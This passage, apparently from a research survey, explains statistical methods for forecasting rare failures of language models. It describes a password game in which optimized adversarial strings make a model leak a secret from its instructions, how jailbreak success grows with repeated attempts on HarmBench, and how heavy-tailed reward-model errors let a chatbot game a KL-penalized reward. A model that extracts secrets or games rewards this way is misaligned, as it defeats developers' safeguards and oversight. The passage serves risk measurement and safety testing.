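To fit a line to the ten highest scores, the tester has to estimate how rare each one is. The method assigns the i-th highest of m scores a survival probability of i/(m + 1), known as its plotting position. Over many repeated tests, this is the correct average for the survival probability at that score. But the line uses the logarithm of the survival probability, and the average of that logarithm is not the logarithm of i/(m + 1).

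In a test of 1,000 queries, for example, the highest score has about a 10% chance of being rarer than one in 10,000. Such a draw hardly changes the average survival probability, since 1/10,000 and 1/2,000 are both close to zero, but it has a large effect when the average is taken on a logarithmic scale. The table compares the rarity assigned to several scores with their typical rarity, averaged on that scale.

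| Rank among 1,000 scores | Assigned rarity | Typical rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 1,782 |
| 2nd | 1 in 501 | 1 in 656 |
| 5th | 1 in 200 | 1 in 222 |
| 10th | 1 in 100 | 1 in 105 |

The method assumes that queries become ten times rarer between the tenth-highest score and the highest, but they typically become about 17 times rarer. It therefore overestimates how much the score rises with each tenfold change in rarity. This makes the line too steep, and the error grows the further the tester extends it. Mackay, Richards and Jonathan (2026), in *Diagnostic Tools for Extreme Value Regression Models*, show that for large samples the gap between assumed and typical rarity at the highest score approaches Euler's constant, about 0.58 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 1.78. They warn that readers of such a plot may mistake this gap for a fault in the tail model.

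The method also predicts ln S from the score, instead of the score from ln S, which makes the line even steeper and raises the forecast. But it reads the line at a rarity of one in n, which lowers the forecast, because the highest of n scores typically has a rarity of about one in 1.8n. For 44 evaluation queries and 891 deployment queries, Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that the plotting positions add 1.08 s to the average forecast, the direction of the fit adds 0.50 s, and the choice of one in n subtracts 0.58 s. Together, these make the forecast about 1.0 s too high on average.

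For large evaluation sets and k = 10, the average of Z is

0.318 × ln(n/m) + 0.061

A simulation of a million tests on an exactly exponential tail matched the theory to within about 0.005. The last column of the next table converts the error into deployment size. For example, the average forecast for a deployment 100 times larger than the test would be right for a deployment 4.6 times larger than that one.

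| n/m | Average error on an exponential tail | Deployment size for which the average forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.28 s | 1.3 n |
| 10 | +0.79 s | 2.2 n |
| 100 | +1.53 s | 4.6 n |
| 1,000 | +2.26 s | 9.6 n |

With s = 0.67 and a ratio of 100, the average forecast would be too high by about 1.0 in ψ, which would turn a true elicitation probability of 50% into a forecast of 78%.

A tester can remove most of this bias by changing the plotting positions. Gringorten's 1963 formula for Gumbel-distributed data, (i − 0.44)/(m + 0.12), keeps the average error between −0.42 s and +0.20 s across 49 combinations of k and n/m. Schwarzer and Niekum also derive corrections that make the average error exactly zero on an exponential tail, but the correction depends on k.

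The bias is only a small part of the rank term. For 44 evaluation queries and 891 deployment queries, it contributes 1.0 s² of the 10.4 s² mean squared error. The exact corrections lower the total to about 7 s². No forecast that uses only the top ten scores, and shifts and stretches with them, can get below 5.1 s². So even on a perfectly straight tail, the typical error of such a forecast is at least 2.3 s, which is how much the score rises when queries become ten times rarer.

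### Tails that bend

The straight line overestimates a tail that is lighter than exponential, such as the normal distribution's, so C is positive. It underestimates a heavier tail, such as the lognormal's, so C is negative.

Using more scores reduces the noise but can increase the error from curvature. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this on WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. When the risk score was the length of the response, the average error closely followed the prediction for a straight tail, including a change from positive to negative at around k = 80. They also scored responses by how improbable their words were on average under Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. With that score, the average error grew from 1.1 s at k = 10 to 6.7 s at k = 500, which they attribute to curvature. A forecast that keeps moving in one direction as k grows may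 therefore come from a curved tail.

### Kinds of query that the test never contained

To study the occupancy term, Schwarzer and Niekum built a password game. The model's instructions contain a secret password that it must not reveal, and every query is an attempt to extract it. Most queries use ordinary templates for getting around those instructions, but 0.32% end in a string of characters that an algorithm has optimized to make the model leak the password.

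If queries arrive independently, the chance that a test of 44 contains none of these optimized queries is

(1 − 0.0032)^44 ≈ 0.87

and the chance that a deployment of 891 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0032)^891 ≈ 0.94

Both happen together about 82% of the time. In those cases, the tester fits a line to the template queries, but an optimized query usually has the highest score in deployment.

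The resulting errors can be very large. In a version of the game with stricter instructions, three of the 891 deployment queries for one password had a better than 10% chance of drawing it out, and the forecast for the worst query was ten orders of magnitude too low. That split of the queries into evaluation and deployment sets was unusually bad, but the typical error over 200 random splits for the same password was still about five orders of magnitude. Schwarzer and Niekum designed the game to produce this problem, so the figures show how large the occupancy term can get but not how common the problem is.

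A tester would need about 935 queries to have a 95% chance of including at least one optimized query. One isn't enough for a good forecast, because a single extreme point among the top ten can shift the whole line. The line could describe these dangerous queries themselves if the test included at least ten of them, but a 95% chance of that requires about 5,000 queries. For a kind of query that occurs once in a million, it would require about 16 million.

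No change to the forecasting formula would help, whether a different k, different plotting positions or a fitted generalized Pareto distribution. If two models differ only in how they respond to the optimized strings, a test without those strings gives both the same scores and therefore the same forecast, as with the hidden fault described earlier. A developer with records of earlier forecasts could add the average shortfall as a margin, but the right margin depends on how the new model responds to the missing queries, and the scores contain no information about that.

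*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves a more general result. The missing mass is the total probability of the kinds of outcome that a sample does not contain. For any method of estimating it, there is a distribution on which the relative error exceeds a fixed amount, with at least a fixed probability, at arbitrarily large sample sizes. The proof constructs pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples even though their missing masses differ by a factor of 1.4. A parallel theorem covers the probability that a new score will exceed every score observed so far.

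The theorem shows that no method can work for every distribution, so a tester has to assume something about the tail. Estimates may still be good in practice, because the error that the theorem guarantees is only about one part in 10,000. The best-known estimator, Good–Turing, estimates the missing mass as the share of the sample that belongs to kinds seen exactly once. It works well for heavy-tailed distributions, where there are many rare kinds and some of them always turn up. In the password game, a typical test of 44 queries would contain about 11 from each of four families and nothing else. No kind would appear exactly once, so Good–Turing would put the missing mass at zero. The correct figure is 0.32%, but a tester who knew it still wouldn't know how the model responds to the missing queries.

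### Eleven models and real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on 85,601 English prompts labeled toxic in the WildChat dataset. They computed the risk score from the probability that a model's response would begin with a word on a list of offensive words. The 11 models, six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and five of Google's Gemma 3, ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For each model and each of several deployment sizes, they drew 200 random pairs of evaluation and deployment sets.

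The table shows how far the forecasts from 44 prompts fell short for each model, at the deployment size where that model's result was worst. A factor of 8 means that, at the median of the 200 draws, the worst prompt's true probability was eight times the forecast.

| Model | Parameters | Forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 55 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 8 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 5 |
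| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 46 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 26 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 34 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 26 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 160 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 28 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 246 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 19 |

The errors show no consistent trend with model size. They are measured at each model's worst deployment size, so they look larger than they would at a typical size, and they show only that every model had some size at which the forecast was too low. Their magnitude is in line with earlier results, since the forecasts Jones and colleagues made from 100 queries were off by a factor of about 105 on average. It is more surprising that the errors for all eleven models are in the dangerous direction, with forecasts that were too low.

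The evaluation sets were also small. The ten highest of 44 scores are the top 23%, so the line fitted to them described fairly ordinary toxic prompts. But larger sets did not always give accurate forecasts. In one case, Schwarzer and Niekum used 250 evaluation prompts and fitted the line to the top 50. The worst of 2,050 deployment prompts had a 3.2% chance of drawing an offensive first word from Qwen3-0.6B, about 60 times the forecast. They chose this example for its large error, the ninth-largest underestimate among 40 such sets.

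To examine the tails themselves, they scored much larger samples of WildChat prompts in five ways and forecast the highest score in deployments ten times the size of the test. The table gives the average error in units of s. If the tail were exponential, this error would be about 0.79 in every column. A response's improbability is −ln p, where p is the probability that Qwen3-0.6B assigns to its text.

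| Risk score | m = 1,000 | m = 5,000 | m = 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an offensive first word | −2.53 | +0.35 | +3.38 |
| Toxicity, as rated by a classifier | +1.09 | +2.46 | +0.95 |
| Length of the response | +0.58 | +1.85 | +0.99 |
| Average improbability per word fragment | +1.71 | +0.83 | +0.60 |
| Total improbability of the response | +1.32 | −0.66 | −2.14 |

Only the average improbability moved steadily towards the value for an exponential tail. For offensive first words, the score closest to the one in the eleven-model test, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts and too high with 25,000. Part of the overestimate with 25,000 prompts may be an artefact. The researchers drew 250,000 deployment prompts, with repeats, from a pool of 121,097, so the deployment set could not contain anything rarer than the pool did. On an exponential tail, this would add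 less than one unit to the overestimate.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that several of these scores have a ceiling. If the deployment set reaches the ceiling but the test's top ten scores don't, the forecast line keeps rising while the true scores level off. They call this reverse occupancy because an unseen feature of the tail makes the forecast too high instead of too low. The same calculation for a uniform distribution, which has a hard upper limit, left a similar unexplained error. The evidence is still weak because the split between curvature and remainder depends heavily on how they estimate the curvature. For response length, one reasonable choice gave a curvature term of −4.7 s and another gave +2.5 s.

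### When the test and deployment inputs differ

All of this assumes that the evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If they don't, the error includes another term, the difference between the two distributions' one-in-n scores:

Q_eval(n) − Q_deploy(n)

Schwarzer and Niekum prove that closeness between the two distributions, by two standard measures, doesn't guarantee that this term is small. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average, over deployment scores, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each score is in deployment than in testing. The other is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For any limit on these two measures, however strict, and any gap D, however large, there are distributions within the limit whose one-in-n scores differ by at least D, provided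 n is large enough.

To prove this, suppose the test scores have an exponential distribution with s = 1. The deployment scores have the same distribution, except that ln n + D is added to a fraction 2/n of them. At least two in n deployment scores then lie above ln n + D, whereas the test score exceeded once in n is ln n. As n grows, the altered fraction shrinks so quickly that both measures approach zero.

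For n = 1,000,000 and D = 10, the KL divergence is at most 0.00003 and the Wasserstein distance at most 0.00005. The one-in-a-million score is 13.8 in testing and at least 23.8 in deployment. Scores drawn from the test distribution exceed 23.8 about once in 22 billion draws. If the developer compared 10,000 scores from each distribution, the deployment sample would have only a 2% chance of containing any altered scores.

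Failure probabilities can change just as sharply. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a billion under the test distribution. If the deployment distribution has a KL divergence of only 0.001 from the test distribution, the probability in deployment could be as high as about one in 10,000. The same divergence separates two normal distributions whose means differ by less than 5% of a standard deviation, a difference that would be hard to notice in a sample of ordinary size.

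Statisticians have found similar results when calculating the worst case among all distributions close to a given one. According to *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021), if the original tail follows a power law and closeness is measured by KL divergence, the worst-case survival function falls only in proportion to 1/ln x. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) gives an example in which ordinary extreme value estimates severely underestimate the true quantile. It also notes that bounds based on KL divergence can be rather pessimistic, and proposes other measures of closeness that allow less extreme tails.

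A limit on the tail itself would be more useful. If every high score is at most ρ times as common in deployment as in testing, the developer can allow for the shift by forecasting for ρ × n queries instead of n. In the worked example, setting ρ = 10 would raise the forecast for 100,000 queries from 81% to 96%. Even then, the forecast can be too low for the other reasons, and the developer has to justify the value of ρ without having seen the far tail of either distribution.

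In the password game, the forecasts became much worse when Schwarzer and Niekum drew the evaluation queries only from the mildest family of templates and the deployment queries from the other families. The mildest family never had more than a 0.7% chance of extracting the password. The typical error rose from a factor of about 60 to about 5,000, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

Jones and colleagues suggest building the evaluation set from past usage or a small beta test. That helps only while usage stays the same, and people tend to find new uses for a more capable model. Williams and colleagues, whose forecasts for OpenAI relied on recent user conversations, warn against taking their good results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. They also found that WildChat predicted misbehaviour in deployment substantially less well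 than OpenAI's own traffic did. The eleven-model test drew both its evaluation and deployment sets from WildChat, so it is probably a poor guide to the size of the errors on a current commercial service.

### Why the earlier forecasts were mostly too high

Two features of Jones and colleagues' experiments made the rank term more likely to dominate. First, all the queries for a topic came from one narrow source, so the evaluation set was less likely to miss a dangerous kind of query than if the queries had come from real users. Second, the deployment sets for worst-query risk were 10 to 900 times larger than the evaluation sets. With k = 10 and an exponential tail, the average forecast would then be too high by between 0.8 s and 2.2 s, and by more for longer extrapolations. This matches the growing upward bias they observed in their red-teaming experiment.

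Noise can account for many of the 34% of forecasts that were too low. With 44 evaluation queries and 891 deployment queries, Z has an average of 1.0 but a standard deviation of about 3, so a large minority of forecasts will be too low even when the tail is perfectly straight.

Real prompts cover many more topics and styles, and Schwarzer and Niekum used a smaller evaluation set. Both differences make it more likely that the line will describe ordinary prompts while something unusual produces the worst response. They did not measure how much of the eleven models' shortfall came from missing kinds of prompt and how much came from curvature. The two are hard to tell apart with only 44 prompts, because a rare group of high-scoring prompts also makes the overall tail bend upwards.

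The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but a developer can't assume that a forecast for a new model will err on the high side. If the evaluation set is large enough, the developer can check for some causes of low forecasts by using a random tenth of the set to forecast the highest score in the whole set. A forecast far below the actual highest score would reveal a bend, or a kind of query that appears in the full set but not in the tenth. The check can't detect a kind of query that is missing from the full set.

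## Can the heaviness of a model's failure tail be measured reliably?

The Gumbel-tail method assumes an exponential tail. A tester who doubts that assumption could estimate the tail shape ξ from the scores instead, but the estimate would have to be precise. In the earlier worked example, the failure probabilities at the two ends of the 95% interval for ξ differed by a factor of nearly 70,000. A heavy tail could also defeat a common safeguard during training.

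### How a heavy tail could defeat a training penalty

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first build a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a response, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. They also penalize the chatbot for moving away from the original model, usually in proportion to the KL divergence between the two, in the hope that staying close will limit how much it can exploit the reward model's errors.

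Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that heavy-tailed errors can make this penalty ineffective. They treat the measured reward as V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. If X has a heavy tail and V a light one, a chatbot can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original, yet be no more useful than the original. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

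The proof constructs such a chatbot. Pick a very high reward t and raise the probability of responses that score above t to c/t, leaving all other proportions unchanged. Since those responses score at least t, the average reward rises by about c or more. If S(t) is their original probability, the KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / S(t)]

As t rises, c/t shrinks while −ln S(t) grows. In a heavy tail, −ln S(t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero. The table gives the divergence for c = 10, where the average reward rises by at least 10 in every case.

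| Distribution of the original rewards | Tail shape ξ | t = 100 | t = 10,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0 | 500 | 50,000 | 5 million |
| Exponential, S(t) = e^(−t) | 0 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Lognormal | 0 | 0.98 | 0.038 | 0.0009 |
| Power law, S(t) = t^(−3) | 1/3 | 1.06 | 0.020 | 0.0003 |

The lognormal row shows that a tester could establish that ξ is exactly zero and still not rule out catastrophic Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues call a tail heavy if it eventually falls more slowly than every exponential curve. That definition includes all tails with positive ξ, but also some with ξ = 0, such as the lognormal.

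The theorem shows that such chatbots exist but doesn't show that training would produce one. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence. They also note that a reward with an upper limit prevents the problem.

Light-tailed errors are safer, but only under a further condition. If X is light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets the true value rise indefinitely. Independence probably fails in practice. Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, only on responses with V between −1 and 1. Among responses with extremely high measured rewards, nearly all will be mediocre ones with large errors, and their average V approaches 1 however high the threshold. (Kwa and colleagues, who use this example,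 give the limit as 0, but their conclusion that the true value stays limited is correct.)

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 responses from the chatbot Llama 2 7B. The rewards looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous. For those strings, the Hill estimate of ξ was about 0.2 at the highest scores but fluctuated at lower ones.

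They also ran an automated search for strings with very high rewards. A chatbot that produced the best string it found 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. At the same divergence, the chatbot could always give a response from the top 1 in 630,000 of its ordinary responses, ranked by reward. This is reassuring, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, and the experiments measured the total reward, not the error in it.

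Later work suggests that a measurement made before training may not describe the tail that training produces. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But they also trained a small model to attack a reward model by feeding it raw word fragments, which allowed nonsense to score well. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's, though not necessarily heavy in the theorem's sense, since an exponential tail is also heavier than normal. As training went on, the score from a second reward model rose and then fell while the targeted reward kept climbing.

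Light tails don't prevent this kind of failure either. In best-of-n sampling, a system generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analysed what happens when correct and incorrect answers both have normally distributed rewards. If correct answers have the higher mean (μ_c > μ_w) but incorrect ones have the larger standard deviation (σ_w > σ_c), sampling more responses helps at first and then hurts. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at about

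n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

For example, if the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, this happens at about 260 responses, although both tails have ξ = 0. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs and found that incorrect answers often had the larger variance. Conversely, a heavy tail can be harmless if most of the highest-scoring answers are correct.

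It is therefore hard to tell from the scores alone whether selecting for high scores is dangerous. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested this on 65 combinations of task and reward model. In six of them, all involving code generation, the top-scoring eighth of responses was less accurate than the average response. A statistic based on the accuracy of the top-scoring responses could predict where a limit on n would help. It ranked a case where the limit helped above one where it didn't 98% of the time. A statistic based only on the spread of the highest scores did so 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

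### Five checks and three false positives

Zhou asked whether ξ could reveal differences between language models that simpler statistics miss. Four open models, with between 3 billion and 12 billion parameters, each completed the same 30,000 prompts, and a classifier scored the completions for toxicity. Before the full experiment, Zhou set five conditions for comparing the tail shapes of two models:

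1. Their average scores must be practically equal, with the whole 95% interval for the difference inside ±0.10.
2. The averages of their worst tenth of scores must be practically equal, with the interval inside ±0.20.
3. Each model must have at least 500 scores above the threshold.
4. A goodness-of-fit test must not reject the generalized Pareto distribution for either model.
5. For both models, ξ must change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentage points up or down.

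The first two conditions require evidence that the models are alike, not just a failure to find a difference, because a test with too little data can miss a real one. A pair that meets all five conditions counts as having different tail shapes only if the two estimates of ξ differ by more than 0.10 and their 95% intervals don't overlap.

A pilot with 2,000 prompts produced the first false positive. Zhou added random noise to Qwen2.5-3B's internal representation of the prompts, and ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97. The goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fits, but each estimate used only 100 exceedances, so the difference of 0.28 was about one standard error. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

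The second false positive was the apparent heavy tail of the raw toxicity scores (ξ of 0.9 to 1.2), which disappeared when Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)). The goodness-of-fit test rejected the raw fit for three of the four models, but it rejected none of the log-odds fits at the top 1%. Zhou attributes the problem to the upper limit of the raw scores, and scores did cluster near that limit. For Mistral-Nemo, the largest model, 14% of the top 1% of scores were above 0.9, and a fit to that top 1% gave ξ = −1.01.

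The upper limit explains the value of −1.01 but probably not the values near +1. Scores clustering at a limit lower ξ, and most of the scores in the top 5% were far below the limit. In the pilot, Qwen's worst tenth of scores averaged only 0.02. The positive values more likely came from measuring toxicity as a probability, which can make a light tail look heavy.

The third false positive appeared after the conversion to log-odds. Zhou compared the models at five thresholds, from the top 5% to the top 1%. Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B seemed to differ only at the top 3%, where their estimates of ξ were 0.139 apart and the intervals didn't overlap. But across a wider range of thresholds, Qwen's estimate varied with a standard deviation of 0.17, so a change of threshold alone could produce a gap of that size. The difference therefore failed the fifth condition, although a researcher who reported only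 the top 3% could have published it as a finding.

### How much data a comparison needs

The number of exceedances needed to compare two models follows from the standard error of ξ. If both tails have about the same shape and each model has k exceedances, detecting a true difference Δξ requires

k ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / (Δξ)²

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For ξ near zero and a difference of 0.10, the formula gives about 15.7/0.01, or 1,570 exceedances per model. If ξ were near 1, each model would need four times as many.

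| Difference in ξ | Exceedances per model | Prompts per model, using the top 5% | Prompts per model, using the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 | 628,000 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 | 157,000 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 | 39,300 |

These are minimum figures, because Zhou's rule is stricter than the standard test behind the formula. In simulations with at least 1,500 exceedances per model, the rule detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time. When the true difference is 0.10, about half of all estimates fall below 0.10, and the rule rejects all of these. The true difference had to be about 0.15 for the rule to detect it 80% of the time.

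No pair of models passed, but this is weak evidence that their tails are alike, because only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B were similar enough on the first two conditions. Their estimates differed by 0.095. Halving the tolerances would have left no eligible pair, and doubling them would have left three, none with a difference above 0.10.

The final comparison was also less sensitive than the 46% suggests. Zhou chose the top 1% after seeing the data, because it was the only threshold at which the generalized Pareto distribution fitted all four models. But the top 1% of 30,000 scores is 300, fewer than the 500 that Zhou's third condition requires. With 300 exceedances each, two estimates near zero must be about 0.23 apart before their intervals stop overlapping. If the true difference were 0.10, the intervals would be separate about 6% of the time. The fifth condition can't apply in full either, since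 no threshold lies two percentage points above the top 1%.

Zhou also scored the same completions by how improbable they were under another language model, a measure with no upper limit. The generalized Pareto distribution failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model at all three thresholds tried, so Zhou couldn't compare the shapes of the tails. The highest-scoring completions included fragments of computer code, website boilerplate and stray end markers. Because the tail mixes different kinds of text, a single ξ may not describe it at any practical threshold.

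The study gives good reasons for its five conditions, but its simulations tested only the final rule and the sample size. Zhou has not yet found real data in which a difference in tail shape meets all five, so nobody knows how often a genuine difference would fail them.

### The shape depends on the scale

Suppose a score X has an exponential tail with scale σ, so that P(X > x) = e^(−x/σ) and ξ = 0. If another tester records Y = e^X instead, then

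P(Y > y) = P(X > ln y) = y^(−1/σ)

This is a power law with ξ = σ. Both testers rank every response in the same order, but one finds an exponential tail and the other a heavy one. The same thing happens with toxicity scores, because a small probability s is almost equal to the exponential of its log-odds. If the log-odds have an exponential tail with a scale of about 1, the raw probabilities will look like a power law with ξ near 1 until they approach their upper limit. This would explain the values between 0.9 and 1.2.

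The phrase "heavy tail" can mean opposite things. In *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), rewards run from 0 to 1, and a prompt has a heavy tail if many of its responses score close to 1. Their index comes from a version of the Hill estimator that uses the distance to the upper limit. It equals −ξ, so their heaviest tails have the most negative ξ, the reverse of the usual convention. Hsu and colleagues use the index to decide how strongly to favour high-scoring responses to each prompt, and they acknowledge that it can be noisy with fewer than 50 responses.

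Whether the choice of scale matters depends on how a system uses the scores. Best-of-n sampling uses only their order, so changing the scale without changing the order can't affect which response wins, as Gui and colleagues point out. RLHF also uses the size of the rewards. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by raising the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign, which preserves the order but makes extreme rewards far larger. They trained a chatbot on the transformed rewards with a KL penalty. As the chatbot moved further from the original model, its score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

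A developer can sometimes avoid a heavy tail by compressing the reward, but this is risky when the size of an outcome matters. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a developer caps the profits and losses that a trading program learns from, so training penalizes a ruinous loss no more than a large one. It makes sense to ask whether trading losses are heavy-tailed, because money has a natural scale. But an elicitation probability can be measured on several equally reasonable scales, including p itself, its log-odds and the ψ of the Gumbel-tail method, so a claim that a model's failures are heavy-tailed means little unless it specifies the scale.

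### Averages of the worst scores

A tester who only wants to compare models can avoid estimating ξ by averaging a chosen worst fraction of the scores. This average is called conditional value at risk, or tail value at risk. For the worst 5% of 10,000 scores, it is the mean of the 500 highest.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) ranks models by comparing these averages at every fraction, from the very worst outcomes to the whole set. If one model does at least as well as another at every fraction, economists say it has second-order stochastic dominance over the other, and anyone who prefers better outcomes and dislikes risk should choose it. Real models rarely meet this condition perfectly, so the method measures how far each pair departs from it.

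They tested 12 models on 5,000 instructions, combining eight quality measures into one score. Flan-T5 ranked sixth by average win rate but close to last by the tail averages. Win rate, the usual leaderboard statistic, measures how often a model beats its rivals, not how badly it loses. In a second test, on toxicity, the tail averages gave the same overall ranking of five models as a comparison of ordinary quantiles, so they added little there.

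Tail averages also depend on the scale of the score. Nitsure and colleagues deal with this by replacing each measurement with its rank among the results of all the models. Ranks make different measures comparable but discard how much worse an extreme result is than the next one. On the original scale, a few huge scores can dominate the average if the tail is heavy. For ξ of 1 or more, the true average is infinite and the sample average never converges.

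For lighter tails, the average is much easier to estimate than the shape, but it is little help in predicting events beyond the data. In the earlier worked example, where 500 scores exceeded a threshold u, the average of those scores would be about u + 0.92 for ξ = −0.088, u + 1.00 for ξ = 0 and u + 1.10 for ξ = 0.088, with σ fixed at 1. The three models would look similar to a tester, although their probabilities of a failure at u + 10 differ by a factor of up to 20 million.

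## How does risk grow when someone can try the same request many times?

An attacker who wants the answer to one particular request can keep trying it until the model complies. This differs from worst-query risk, which concerns the most dangerous of many different queries. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, as with repeated uses of a system. In an example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), p is 1%, and the chance of at least one success rises to about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400, with no change to the model.

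Safety tests usually cover a list of harmful requests and report the share on which an attacker succeeds at least once within N attempts. A tester can't calculate this share from the average success probability. Suppose half the requests on a list have a success probability of 10% and the other half 0.1%. The average is about 5%. If every request had that probability, an attacker would succeed on more than 99% of them within 100 attempts. On the mixed list, the attacker succeeds on only 55%, which includes nearly all the easy requests but fewer than a tenth of the hard ones. A thousand attempts raise the share to 82%, almost entirely because the attacker succeeds on more of the hard requests.

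Worst-query risk therefore depends on the highest probabilities in the distribution, while the growth in risk from repeated attempts depends on the lowest.

### The Beta law

To forecast that growth, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that success probabilities across requests follow a Beta distribution. This flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 has a density proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). The smaller α is, the more requests have success probabilities close to zero.

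The share of requests with no success after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N. For a Beta distribution, there is a simple way to calculate it. Among requests that have withstood j attempts, the average chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α + β + j). This chance falls as j grows, because the easier requests drop out first. Multiplying the chances of withstanding each attempt gives

share with no success = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

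Each factor equals 1 − α/(α + β + j), and its logarithm is about −α/j when j is large. The sum of 1/j up to N grows like ln N, so the logarithm of the whole product falls like −α ln N. This gives the power law

share with no success ≈ C × N^(−α)

where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole.

Making ten times as many attempts therefore multiplies the share of requests with no success by 10^(−α), which is about 0.4 when α = 0.4. If an attacker has succeeded on 50% of requests after 100 attempts at each, about 20% will still have no success after 1,000, so the attacker will have succeeded on about 80%. The table compares this case with others that also start from 50%.

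| Success probabilities | Success within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 | Within 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every request | 50% | 99.9% | practically 100% |
| Beta, α = 1 | 50% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Beta, α = 0.4 | 50% | 80% | 92% |
| Beta, α = 0.15 | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| 1 for half the requests, 0 for the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already derived the same power law for models that make repeated attempts at difficult problems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that the power law doesn't require a Beta distribution. Under mild conditions, the share with no success after N attempts falls as N^(−b) if and only if the density of success probabilities p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. One model in their data, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. Attackers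 succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so the data contained no very hard requests to slow the decline.

Under this law, the number of attempts needed for a first success exceeds N with probability C × N^(−α), which in extreme value theory is a heavy tail with shape ξ = 1/α. With α = 0.4, ξ is 2.5, and the average number of attempts needed is infinite. The extreme events in this tail are good for the developer, since they are requests that need unusually many attempts to succeed.

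### Forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000

Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They used three attack methods, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts at every request. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request at random, used them to forecast the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, and compared the forecast with the full data. They repeated this five times.

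They fitted α and β by maximum likelihood to the number of successes on each request. A request with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as one whose probability is probably low, not as one whose probability is zero. Their main forecast starts from the share observed after n attempts and uses only α to extend it:

forecast = 1 − (1 − share after n) × (n/N)^α

The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 results in its main table average 1.66.)

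The baseline was easy to beat because it treats each request's observed success rate as its true probability. It therefore predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, and that one with a single success is almost certain to succeed within 1,000. In effect, it predicts that the share of requests that have succeeded at least once will barely rise after the first 100 attempts. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the baseline predicted 63.4%, the Beta law predicted 74.3%, and the true figure was 75.2%.

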